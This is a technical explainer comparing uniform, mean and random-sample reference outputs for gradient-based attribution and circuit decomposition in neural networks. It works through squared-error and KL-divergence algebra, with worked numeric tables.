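# Choosing a reference output for attribution in neural networks: uniform, mean and random-sample references compared

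## What a reference output is, and the three candidates

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Attribution scores how much one part of the input or network contributes to the output. The part may be an input pixel, an activation (a number the network computes along the way) or a direction in the space of weights. Any such score compares the output with a starting vector, called the reference output. This could be a uniform vector, which has the same value in every position, the network's mean output over the data, or its output for another input drawn at random.

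### Outputs, slopes and distances

An image classifier with 1,000 classes produces 1,000 raw scores for each picture. These scores are called logits and can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A regression network predicts quantities instead of classes, so it has no softmax, and its output is the vector of predictions.

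To test whether part of a network matters, one can perturb it, which means changing it and running the network again. One can also compute a gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast a number changes when each weight (or each input) changes slightly. A gradient takes less compute, but it describes the change in a single number, and the network's output is a vector. The slopes of every output with respect to every weight form a table called the Jacobian. To get one slope per weight, one first has to reduce the output to a single number.

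A divergence does this by giving a number for how far the output is from a reference. For regression, the usual choice is squared error, the sum or average of the squared differences at each position. For probabilities, it is KL divergence, D(r‖p) = Σ rᵢ log(rᵢ/pᵢ), where r is the reference and p the predicted distribution. KL divergence is zero when the two are equal and increases as they become more different. The order of the arguments matters. With the probabilities above and a uniform reference of 1/3 for each class, D(r‖p) is about 0.31 and D(p‖r) is about 0.27.

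### Why a score needs a comparison point

A toy network that multiplies its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, outputs 1 on the input (1, 1). Replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the output by 1, replacing it with ½ lowers the output by ½, and replacing it with 1 changes nothing. All three are correct measures of how much x₁ mattered, because each compares x₁ with a different value.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same function to show that more careful methods also have this problem. They apply integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a straight line from a starting input to the actual one, and change only the starting input. From (0, 0), x₁ and x₂ rise together and each gets a credit of ½. From (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so it gets all the credit and x₁ gets none.

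The same thing happens with trained networks. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains a network's forecasts for the Lorenz-63 system, a small chaotic model whose states trace out two lobes. When the starting point is the average state, the explanations treat the two lobes roughly symmetrically. When it is an extreme state at the edge of the left lobe, the same method gives different explanations for the same network. The paper concludes that neither set of explanations is wrong and "only the question differs". It also warns that a variable may appear "important" simply because its value lies far from the chosen starting point.

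A plain gradient needs no comparison point, since it describes the slope at a single point, but it can miss an input's effect on the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit, although the output would be 0 if the input were 0. They trace the need for a comparison point to the way people assign blame, which involves imagining the outcome without the cause.

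What counts as absence is a choice. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) uses this choice as one of two axes for sorting explanations, and separates "why this prediction?" from "why class A rather than class B?". It places integrated gradients in the first group. That classification seems questionable, since the method needs a chosen starting point to compare against.

### Reference inputs and reference outputs

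Both starting points in the multiplication example have a reference output of 0, because 0 × 0 and 1 × 0 are both 0. The amount to explain is therefore 1 in both cases, yet the credit is divided differently. This shows that a reference input carries more information than its reference output. The literature often uses the word "baseline" for either, which makes it easy to apply a finding about one to the other without noticing.

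Integrated gradients start from a reference input x′ and produce attributions that add up to f(x) − f(x′). Choosing x′ therefore also sets the reference output, f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the score at the reference input is close to zero, but they warn that a near-zero score is not enough. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" becomes exactly zero, and attributions that start from this picture could then reflect the alteration.

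Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, choose the reference output first and then search for an input that produces it. They study binary classifiers and use the output value at which the decision flips, which is 0.5 in their experiments. Even a single-layer network with more than one continuous feature has infinitely many such inputs, so they also require every feature to be at a comparable point of its own distribution. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. They also point out that drawing reference inputs at random from the data prevents the user from setting the reference value on the output.

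We can choose a reference output r directly and measure the residual f(x) − r, without finding an input that produces r. Evidence about reference inputs therefore may not apply to reference outputs. A black image is a uniform input, but its output need not be uniform. The output for the average input can also differ from the average output. With two data points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the multiplication network has a mean output of ½, while its output for the mean input (½, ½) is ¼. Only the random sample provides both a reference input and a reference output, since the network's output for the sampled input serves as the reference output.

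### The three candidates

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) compares these references. Its method, L3D, looks for subnetworks, which are directions in weight space that affect the output for some inputs and hardly at all for others. L3D uses the gradient of D(f(x, W), r) with respect to the weights W, taken at the trained weights, so it needs a value for r before it can start. D is a normalised mean squared error for small regression networks and KL divergence for the language and image models the paper also tests.

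For a gradient taken at the trained weights, the reference r can't be the network's own output for x, because the divergence is then zero, its smallest possible value, and the gradient vanishes. Comparing against that output is useful only if the method makes a larger change to the network. Goodfire, an interpretability company, does this in a different method for decomposing weights, which switches off many components and checks whether the network still behaves as it did originally.

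Chrisman and colleagues want it to be "neutral and representative", and to capture how the network's outputs typically behave. They considered three options.

A uniform output has the same value in every position. For probabilities, this is 1/n for each of n classes. Regression has no such natural value, so someone has to choose the constant. One objection is that a uniform output ignores the data, which biases the method toward subnetworks that push outputs particularly high or low. The reasoning is that an output far from the constant has a large residual, and large residuals produce large gradients. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes the same effect for reference inputs. When the reference input is a constant vector, features with values far from the constant may get too much credit, and features with values close to it may get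 too little, even when they are important to the decision.

The mean reference averages the outputs position by position over the data or a batch, so unlike the uniform reference, it depends on the data. However, averaging may destroy correlations between outputs and so produce an out-of-distribution vector, unlike anything the network gives for real inputs. For example, if a network's two outputs always agree, giving (1, 1) half the time and (0, 0) the other half, the mean is (½, ½), which the network never produces. A network whose outputs always disagree, giving (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, has the same mean, so the reference can't distinguish the two networks. Averaging can even produce a uniform vector. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the average image often looks uniform because objects appear in different places in different pictures. Similarly, when n classes are equally common and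 the network assigns each the same probability on average, the mean is 1/n everywhere.

Another sample's output is something the network really produces, with its correlations intact. However, each draw gives a different reference and hence a different gradient, and this variance could make the method slow to converge. An unlucky draw can also be uninformative. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of tissue slides through reference inputs, reports that random samples discriminate less well when the input and the reference belong to the same class.

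A small calculation shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Suppose a change in the weights turns the earlier probabilities, (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), into (0.60, 0.31, 0.09). The mean and the two samples in the table are made up for illustration.

| Reference output | Squared error before | Squared error after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.18 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Mean (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
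| Sample A (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.82 | 0.65 | −0.17 |
| Sample B (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | 0.13 | 0.21 | +0.08 |

The same change in the weights moves the output closer to three of these references and further from sample B. The size of the slope also differs, by a factor of about eight between the mean and sample A. L3D keeps the components with the largest absolute slopes, so this size determines whether a direction counts as active for an input.

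Chrisman and colleagues chose the random sample, which they thought "the most principled, and least biased of the three". They say they did not test the choice rigorously. In early prototypes, all three references seemed to give reasonable results on toy models, and the random sample caused no trouble with convergence. They add that other choices may have different strengths.

They give another reason for preferring random references to a single one such as the mean. A gradient is a local slope, so it can mislead where the divergence curves in complicated ways as the weights change, and they hope that random references will average such effects out. Averaging is also meant to make the random sample neutral, since a single draw need not be (sample B is far from neutral). During training, L3D pairs each input with a randomly selected partner. To score how strongly a subnetwork affects one input,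 it averages over many references, ten for the language and image models.

### What kinds of evidence there are

The paper's comparison of the three references was informal, so the case for any of them has to draw on other material. The most secure part of that material is algebra: for a given divergence, one can derive exactly how r enters the gradient, and the result holds for every differentiable network. This derivation can show that a reference gives more weight to certain outputs, but only experiments can show whether that weighting helps anyone find the right subnetworks.

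Researchers can best test a reference output on a small network whose circuits they know in advance, because they can check the answer. Chrisman and colleagues ran L3D on four such toy models, and on a language model and an image model where they had no known circuits to check against. They used a random-sample reference throughout, so the toy-model results can show that this reference works on such networks, but not whether the other two would have done worse. A direct test would run the same decomposition three times, changing only the reference r, and nobody appears to have published one.

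Gradient measurements on trained classifiers give larger-scale evidence, but only for the uniform reference. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) flags unfamiliar inputs using the size of the gradient of the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the softmax output. If this works, gradients measured from a uniform output carry usable information, though flagging an input is a different task from finding the circuit that handled it.

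Direct comparisons between references are common only where researchers set the reference through the input, and the results vary. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) scores 10,000 simulated social-media users by their contribution to a collective outcome. Its top 100 users were the same with an all-zero reference as with the population mean in all five runs. The Lorenz-63 explanations, by contrast, changed visibly with the starting state. Such studies can show that the choice sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes hardly at all, but they cannot rank the three reference outputs. As the multiplication example showed, different reference inputs can share one reference output and still divide the credit differently.

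Researchers also replace parts of an input, or activations inside a network, to see how the output changes. They too must choose between a constant, an average and a value from another input, so the same concerns about out-of-distribution values and variance arise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that when tests of attribution methods delete or insert features, the ranking of the methods is highly sensitive to the replacement value. A replacement value passes through the network's later layers, so an odd one can cause behaviour that never occurs on real data. A reference output doesn't carry this risk because it is used only in the divergence at the end.

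## What the algebra shows for squared error

With squared error, we can work out by hand the reference output's whole effect on the gradient, and the results hold for any differentiable network. For example, a regression network with three outputs might give (4, 4, 8) for half of its inputs and (0, 0, 8) for the other half. Its mean output is then (2, 2, 8), which it never produces. For the uniform reference we can use (4, 4, 4), the vector with equal entries that is closest to the mean output, since 4 is the average of 2, 2 and 8.

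### How the reference enters the gradient

Squared error is D = Σₖ (fₖ(x) − rₖ)², with one term for each output. A small change in a weight w changes output k at the rate ∂fₖ/∂w. By the chain rule, it changes that output's term at the rate 2(fₖ(x) − rₖ) ∂fₖ/∂w. Adding up the terms gives the slope for one weight, and listing the slopes for all the weights gives the gradient:

∇D = 2Jᵀ(f(x) − r)

The Jacobian J has a row for each output and a column for each weight. Its transpose Jᵀ converts the residual, which has one number per output, into a gradient with one number per weight. The reference r appears only in the residual, so J, which describes how the weights affect the outputs for the input x, does not depend on it. The choice of reference therefore determines how much each row of J contributes to the gradient. An output with a residual of zero adds nothing, however strongly the weights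 affect it.

Since subnetworks are directions in weight space, we also need the slope of D along a direction v. Moving along v changes the outputs at the rates Jv, so it changes D at the rate 2(f(x) − r)·Jv. Suppose v raises the first output by one unit per unit step and leaves the other two unchanged. The slope is then 2(f₁ − r₁). For an input with the output (4, 4, 8), this is 0 under the uniform reference and 4 under the mean reference.

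This algebra treats r as a fixed list of numbers. A random-sample reference also comes from the network, so it would change if the weights changed, but Chrisman and colleagues fix it at its value for the trained weights. If they let it vary, the gradient would be 2(J(x) − J(x′))ᵀ(f(x) − f(x′)), where x′ is the sampled input. A subnetwork that shifted both outputs by the same amount would then get a slope of zero.

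### Residuals over the whole data set

The residual's second moment, the average of (f − r)(f − r)ᵀ over many inputs, shows which outputs a reference emphasises. The diagonal of this matrix holds each output's average squared residual, and the other entries hold the average product of two outputs' residuals. When r is the mean output μ, the matrix is the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each output varies and which outputs vary together.

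For any fixed reference, we can write the residual as (f − μ) + (μ − r). Multiplying this by its own transpose gives four products. Two of them contain f − μ only once, and these average to zero because f − μ does. The remaining two give

Σ + (μ − r)(μ − r)ᵀ.

Under the mean reference, the second part is zero, so the second moment is Σ. Under a uniform reference of value c, the second moment is Σ + (μ − c1)(μ − c1)ᵀ, where c1 is the vector with c in every position.

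For a random pair, the residual is f − f′ = (f − μ) − (f′ − μ). The two draws are independent, so the mixed products again average to zero. The other two products each average to Σ, so the total is 2Σ. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning, proves the version for total squared distances, in which the average squared distance between an output and the mean is half the average squared distance between two independent outputs.

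| Reference | Residual for output (4, 4, 8) | Residual for output (0, 0, 8) | Average squared residual of each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (4, 4, 4) | (0, 0, 4) | (−4, −4, 4) | 8, 8, 16 |
| Mean (2, 2, 8) | (2, 2, 0) | (−2, −2, 0) | 4, 4, 0 |
| Random sample | (0, 0, 0) or (4, 4, 0) | (−4, −4, 0) or (0, 0, 0) | 8, 8, 0 |

The third output is always 8, yet it accounts for half of the total squared residual under the uniform reference. Under the other two references, its residual is zero. The uniform reference also introduces a false relationship between the first and third outputs, whose residuals have an average product of −8 even though the third output never varies. A different constant wouldn't solve this. Setting c to 8 removes the third output's residual but raises the average squared residual of the first two from 8 to 40. The extra term disappears only if every output has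 the same mean.

The same term appears in principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. PCA begins by subtracting the mean from every data point. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, study the effect of skipping this step. The second moment gains a term built from the mean, and if the mean is large compared with the spread of the data, the leading direction is close to the direction of the mean. In the three-output example, the leading direction of the residuals under the uniform reference lies about 10° from the offset μ − c1 and 45° from (1, 1, 0), the only direction in which the outputs vary.

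Skipping mean subtraction can do less damage than this. Kim and You ran PCA with and without it on measurements of 150 iris flowers. After they aligned the two plots, the results looked very similar, although most of the points had moved. They also prove that skipping the subtraction leaves all the directions unchanged if the mean points along the main direction of variation.

Researchers sometimes want the extra term. *Constraint-Decomposed Impedance Control from Generative Policy for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026) uses PCA to find the motions that an object such as a hinged door allows, and deliberately measures from zero. Zero motion is possible for every object, so zero is a natural starting point. If all the sampled motions are nearly the same, subtracting their mean would remove the motion that PCA is meant to find.

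A neural network can have something similar. Chrisman and colleagues ask whether a decomposition should include a circuit that is relevant to every output, a kind of "scaffolding" for more specific circuits. In the example, a subnetwork that only holds the third output at 8 has a nonzero slope under the uniform reference, but a slope of zero under the mean and random-sample references, because the third output's residual is then always zero. This is a reason to use a uniform reference if its constant has a meaning, such as "no signal". It's a weak reason if the outputs are in different units, because the same number then means something different for each output.

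The algebra also weakens the objection that averaging destroys correlations between outputs. The residuals around the vector μ have the covariance matrix Σ, which contains every pairwise correlation, even though μ itself contains none. Differences between random pairs have the covariance matrix 2Σ, and the factor of two doesn't affect a method that compares only the relative sizes of components. The two references therefore carry the same information about second moments over the whole data set.

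### Residuals for a single input

L3D also has to decide which subnetworks matter for a particular input, and here the two references differ. Write a for f(x) − μ, the distance of one input's output from the mean. Under the mean reference, the residual for that input is always a, so its second moment is aaᵀ. Under random references, the residual is a − (r − μ). The mixed products average to zero as before, and the second moment becomes

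aaᵀ + Σ.

The mean reference thus measures each input in a single direction, toward or away from the mean, while random references also measure it in every direction in which the network's outputs vary. In the example, Σ adds no new direction because the first two outputs always rise and fall together and a already points in that direction. Suppose instead that the two outputs varied independently, with (4, 4), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0) equally common. For an input with the output (4, 4), the mean reference gives the residual (2, 2). A subnetwork that raises the first output and lowers the second by the same amount has a slope of zero, because the two effects cancel. With (4, 0) as the reference, the residual is (0, 4) and the slope is −8.

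An input whose output equals the mean is the extreme case. The network in the example has no such input, but suppose a new one produces the output (2, 2, 8). The residual under the mean reference is zero, so the gradient is zero and every subnetwork appears irrelevant to this input. Under random references, the residual is (−2, −2, 0) or (2, 2, 0). Either one gives a nonzero gradient if the weights can move the first two outputs in that direction.

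*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) describes the same problem in optimisation. Some training methods estimate the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes) from squared gradients. For squared error, these include the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer as a factor, so the estimate falls toward zero when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, even though the outputs remain sensitive to the weights. In L3D, the problem arises when an output is close to the mean output rather than when the fit is good, because the reference isn't the correct answer.

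How often this happens depends on the network. If it has one normally distributed output, many inputs give an output near the mean. With 100 independent, normally distributed outputs of equal variance, the squared distance from the mean is rarely more than 30% above or below its average, so it is almost never close to zero. But the narrower problem remains, because for each input the mean reference measures only one of the 100 directions.

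### What averaging over random references does

Random references add variation that can slow a method down, and the obvious remedy is to average over many of them. For one input, J is the same for every reference, so we can move it outside the average:

average of 2Jᵀ(f(x) − r) = 2Jᵀ(f(x) − μ)

The right-hand side is the gradient under the mean reference. For an input with the output (4, 4, 8), the residuals under the random references are (0, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0). Their average is (2, 2, 0), which is also the residual under the mean reference. Averaging removes the variance, but it also removes the Σ term that made random references more informative about a single input.

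Even when the network never produces the mean μ, the residual f(x) − μ is an average of differences between outputs that it does produce. The risk in using such a mean as the reference is that these differences cancel, as they do for the (2, 2, 8) input. *Learning in an Uncertain World* (2016) points out that the average of a distribution with two well-separated groups is a poor prediction because it falls between them, where there is little data, but a reference output isn't a prediction.

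*Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) applies the same algebra to training networks that clean up noisy photographs. Under squared error, replacing each training target with a random one that has the same average leaves the best solution unchanged. A network trained with clean photographs as targets scored 31.63 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, one trained with noisy targets scored 31.61, and both learned equally fast. When the noise in neighbouring pixels was correlated, training slowed, but the final quality stayed within 0.1 decibels.

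These experiments suggest that random targets need not seriously hinder convergence. They don't show whether the same is true for L3D, because Lehtinen and colleagues use the gradients to train the network, and small updates average them. L3D instead uses each gradient as data to reconstruct from a few components.

The equivalence extends beyond the trained weights. For any weights W, with the references held fixed,

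average of ‖f(x, W) − r‖² = ‖f(x, W) − μ‖² + (sum of the outputs' variances).

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) uses the same kind of split to analyse networks that predict missing text. The variances don't depend on W, so averaging the divergence over references gives the mean reference's divergence plus a constant. As functions of W, the two therefore have the same slopes and curvature everywhere.

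Under squared error, random references therefore can't average out the effects of a complicated loss surface, though Chrisman and colleagues hope they will. Every reference uses the same J, measured at the same weights, so if those local slopes misrepresent the effect of a larger change, they do so for every reference.

### Averaging after a nonlinear step

A method preserves the extra information if it applies a nonlinear operation to each gradient before averaging, such as taking absolute values or keeping only the k largest slopes (top-k selection). The table uses the direction v from before, which raises only the first output, and assumes that v raises it equally for all three inputs.

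| Output for the input | Slope with reference (4, 4, 8) | Slope with reference (0, 0, 8) | Average slope | Average absolute slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 8) | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 8) | −8 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 8) | −4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The average slope equals the slope from the mean reference in every row. The average absolute slope differs in size from the average slope only for the (2, 2, 8) input, because the two references give slopes of opposite signs only for that input. When an input's output lies at one end of the range, all the slopes share a sign or are zero, so taking absolute values before averaging doesn't change the size of the average.

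The last column suits L3D's purpose better, because v affects all three inputs equally. The mean reference would make v seem to have no effect on the third input, (2, 2, 8). That score of zero would be right if the question were what makes an output differ from the typical one, since this input's output equals the mean.

L3D applies top-k selection to the slopes of individual pairs and takes absolute values in its impact score, both before averaging. Because these nonlinear steps come first, its random references are not just a noisy substitute for the mean. They would be in a method that averaged the gradients first, and using the mean directly would then save computation.

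If we square the slopes instead of taking their absolute values, we can keep the extra information without drawing samples. The average squared slope along v is the squared slope under the mean reference plus 4(Jv)ᵀΣ(Jv). This is 16 + 16 = 32 for the (4, 4, 8) input and 0 + 16 = 16 for the (2, 2, 8) input. Both match the averages of the squared slopes in the table. A method that scored directions this way would need only μ and Σ, although Σ is a very large matrix for a network with many outputs.

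Methods that draw samples have a sampling error. The average of m independent references varies around μ with covariance Σ/m. In the example, the first two outputs each have a variance of 4, so the error in each one's average residual has a standard deviation of 2/√m. This is 2 for one reference, about 0.63 for ten and 0.2 for a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many references. The slope along v has twice this error, so with a single reference its standard deviation is 4, as large as the slope we want to measure for the (4, 4, 8) input. Taking absolute values never increases the variance, and for the (2, 2, 8) input it removes the variance completely because the absolute slope is always 4.

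L3D draws only one partner for each input at a time. But in Chrisman and colleagues' toy experiments, it goes through the data 1,000 times, so each input is paired with about 1,000 partners. This may help explain why they saw no convergence problems.

### When the Jacobian varies between inputs

If J is the same for every input, a residual second moment M becomes a gradient second moment of 4JᵀMJ, and random pairs give exactly twice the result of the mean reference. However, J varies even in a single-layer network that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. The slope for each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, and only the slopes for the added constants are the same for every input. In most larger networks, J also changes as internal units switch on and off.

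Averaging over random references is still equivalent to using the mean for each input, because x is fixed in that comparison, but the factor of two no longer holds. The mean reference gives the average of 4J(x)ᵀaaᵀJ(x) over the data, and random references add the average of 4J(x)ᵀΣJ(x). If a subnetwork is used only for inputs whose output is (2, 2, 8), the first average is zero for that subnetwork and the second isn't, so only random references can be used to find it.

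The added term hardly matters if a subnetwork works only for inputs whose outputs lie far from the mean. The toy networks of Chrisman and colleagues may be close to this case. In the simplest one, each input feature takes a value between 0 and 1 and is usually inactive, and the network tries to reproduce it. If their sparsity setting of 0.05 means that a feature is active in 5% of samples, a perfectly reproduced feature has a mean of 0.025 and a variance of about 0.016. When its value is 0.5, the squared residual is about 0.23 under the mean reference, 0.24 on average under random references, and 0.25 under a uniform reference of zero. With differences this small, it isn't surprising that all three references seemed to work in early prototypes on toy models, and such networks are a poor test of which reference is best.

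### When the error is normalised

The effect of normalising the squared error depends on the divisor. Dividing by the number of outputs only rescales the gradient. Dividing each output's squared error by that output's variance changes how much each output counts, but averaged random references still match the mean. In the example, the third output has zero variance, so the denominator needs a small added constant. Under a uniform reference, that output's residual of 4, divided by a tiny number, would then far outweigh the other outputs.

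Dividing by the squared length of the reference, ‖r‖², breaks the equivalence because shorter references get more weight. The squared lengths of (4, 4, 8) and (0, 0, 8) are 96 and 64, which gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Averaged random references now act like the single reference (1.6, 1.6, 8) instead of the unweighted mean (2, 2, 8). *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (Tinits and Mann, 2025) derives this kind of weighted mean for a single output.

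They also analyse dividing the error by the square of the network's own output. The denominator then changes with the weights, so the network can reduce the error by producing larger outputs, and the variance of the references no longer drops out of the gradient. For a single positive output, the value with the lowest average error moves from the mean to the mean plus the variance divided by the mean. For the first output in the example, taken alone, this value moves from 2 to 2 + 4/2 = 4. Treating the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient removes this bias.

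Chrisman and colleagues call the divergence for their toy models "normalized MSE" and give no formula for it. Whether their averaged gradients would match the mean reference exactly depends on which of these divisions they used.

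## What the algebra shows for probability outputs

For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual divergence is KL divergence, and its gradient depends on the order of the arguments. The order affects which inputs get large gradients and what random references average to. Chrisman and colleagues name KL divergence without specifying the order when they introduce their divergence for language and image models. They write the network's output first, but they use the same notation for squared error, where the order makes no difference because f − r and r − f have the same square.

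### The gradient for each order

The gradient is easiest to find with respect to the logits z. Multiplying it by Jᵀ, where J now holds the derivatives of the logits, gives the gradient with respect to the weights.

Under softmax, log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so a log-probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every class. Since the entries of r add up to one,

D(r‖p) = Σ rᵢ log rᵢ − Σ rᵢzᵢ + log Σ exp(zⱼ).

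The first sum doesn't depend on the weights. A small rise in z_k lowers the divergence through the second sum at the rate r_k and raises it through the last term at the rate p_k. The slope is therefore

∂D(r‖p)/∂z_k = p_k − r_k.

This is the residual, so most of the squared-error results still apply. A fixed reference r that differs from the mean prediction μ again adds (μ − r)(μ − r)ᵀ to the residual's second moment.

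For D(p‖r) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/rᵢ), a rise in z_k raises p_k at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) and lowers every other pᵢ at the rate pᵢp_k. The changes inside the logarithms cancel because the probabilities always add up to one. What remains is

∂D(p‖r)/∂z_k = p_k[log(p_k/r_k) − D(p‖r)].

With the earlier probabilities (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and a uniform reference, the gradient of D(r‖p) is (0.33, −0.09, −0.24) and the gradient of D(p‖r) is (0.28, −0.14, −0.14). Each gradient's entries sum to zero, as they do for any prediction and reference. A subnetwork that raises every logit by the same amount therefore has a slope of zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

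We can write both gradients as a matrix times a difference in logits. Let s be the logits that produce r. The gradient of D(p‖r) is then

(diag(p) − ppᵀ)(z − s),

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which develops an attribution method for language models, proves a similar identity for attention weights, the softmax outputs that control how a language model combines information from different positions. Applied to p and r, the identity is

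p − r = (diag(ℓ) − ℓℓᵀ/τ)(z − s).

Here ℓᵢ = (pᵢ − rᵢ)/(log pᵢ − log rᵢ) is the logarithmic mean of pᵢ and rᵢ, and τ is the sum of these means. When the prediction equals the reference, ℓ equals p and the two matrices are the same, so the order of the arguments hardly matters for predictions close to the reference.

The gap grows when the network gives a class a probability near zero. If p_k is 0.01 and r_k is 0.25, the logarithmic mean is about 0.075, more than seven times p_k. D(p‖r) gives this class little weight because p_k is so small that changing the class's logit barely changes it. D(r‖p) gives the class more weight because r_k is still 0.25.

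### What random references average to

For one input, averaging p − r over random references gives p − μ, where μ is the mean of the predicted probabilities. Averaging over random references is therefore equivalent to using the mean reference under D(r‖p), as it is under squared error.

Under D(p‖r), the gradient depends on log r instead of r. Averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, which multiplies numbers together and takes a root. The average gradient is the one we would get from the reference

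gᵢ = exp(average of log rᵢ) / Z,

where Z makes the entries add up to one. This normalised geometric mean is also what softmax produces from the average of the reference logits. Someone who wants to replace random references with a single mean should therefore average the probabilities for D(r‖p) and the logits for D(p‖r).

The two averages can be far apart. Suppose a network with two classes outputs (0.9999, 0.0001) for a quarter of its inputs and (1/3, 2/3) for the rest. The mean of the probabilities is almost exactly (0.5, 0.5), but the normalised geometric mean is about (0.86, 0.14). The near-certain outputs have a large effect on the geometric mean because they give the second class a probability close to zero, whose logarithm is a large negative number.

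A single reference of this kind can also produce a very large gradient. The table gives the norm of the logit gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) for a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) and a reference of (1 − ε, ε).

| Probability ε in the reference | Norm under D(r‖p) | Norm under D(p‖r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| One in a million | 0.71 | 4.9 |
| One in a trillion | 0.71 | 9.8 |

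Under D(r‖p), the norm cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41. Under D(p‖r), it has no upper limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If a computer rounds a reference probability to zero while p_k is positive, D(p‖r) is infinite.

Random references with near-zero probabilities are probably common in language models, because a word that is plausible after one passage is usually very unlikely after another passage drawn at random. The concern that random references could slow L3D's convergence is therefore more serious for D(p‖r).

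### Does a uniform reference favour extreme outputs?

With four classes, it is easy to test the objection that a uniform reference favours outputs with particularly high or low values. The reference is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and we can compare a confident prediction, (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), with a hesitant one, (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2).

Under D(r‖p), the residuals are (0.72, −0.24, −0.24, −0.24) and (0.15, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05). Their norms are about 0.83 and 0.17, so the confident prediction gets a gradient almost five times as large. This supports the objection, but for any single class the bias is mostly toward high values, because a probability can lie up to 0.75 above the reference and at most 0.25 below it. With 1,000 classes, these limits are 0.999 and 0.001.

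Under D(p‖r), the gradient norm is about 0.15 for the confident prediction and 0.19 for the hesitant one, even though the divergence is much larger for the confident prediction (1.22 against 0.05). The confident prediction's gradient is small because when one probability is close to one, small changes in the logits hardly change any of the probabilities.

The next table varies the highest probability and divides the rest equally among the other three classes.

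| Highest probability | Norm under D(r‖p) | Norm under D(p‖r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

With a uniform reference, the norm of the gradient of D(r‖p) with respect to the logits keeps growing with confidence, whereas that of D(p‖r) peaks at a highest probability of about 0.74 and then falls toward zero. The gradient with respect to the weights also depends on J. If the logits for confident predictions are more sensitive to the weights, for example, this could strengthen the bias toward extreme outputs under D(r‖p) or offset the fall under D(p‖r).

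To see whether random references avoid the problem, suppose the network predicts nearly all inputs with confidence 0.97 and the predicted classes are equally common. The mean prediction is then uniform, so the mean reference has exactly the same bias as the uniform one. For random references, the table gives the norm averaged over the possible draws.

| Divergence | Reference | Confident prediction | Hesitant prediction |
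|---|---|---|---|
| D(r‖p) | Uniform or mean | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| D(r‖p) | Random sample | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| D(p‖r) | Uniform or mean | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| D(p‖r) | Random sample | 0.16 | 0.99 |

Under D(r‖p), random references nearly remove the bias, because even an uncertain prediction is far from most of the confident outputs used as references. Under D(p‖r), they create a strong bias toward uncertain predictions. In this example, the claim that another sample is the least biased choice is therefore true only under D(r‖p).

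These differences matter in L3D because it selects slopes across a whole batch. Chrisman and colleagues describe a setting of 0.1 as keeping the largest 10% of slopes over all inputs and subnetworks combined. Most of the slopes kept can come from inputs with large gradients, so an input with a small gradient may have no active subnetworks.

### Base rates

The uniform and mean references give different results when some classes are more common than others. Suppose the average prediction is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and one input gets the same prediction. The gradient of D(r‖p) for that input has a norm of 0.52 with the uniform reference and zero with the mean reference. Attribution against the uniform reference includes the network's general preference for the first class, while attribution against the mean includes only departures from that preference, which are zero for this input.

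As with the constant third output in the squared-error example, the uniform reference is better for finding every part of the network that affects a prediction, and the mean reference is better for finding what distinguishes one input from another.

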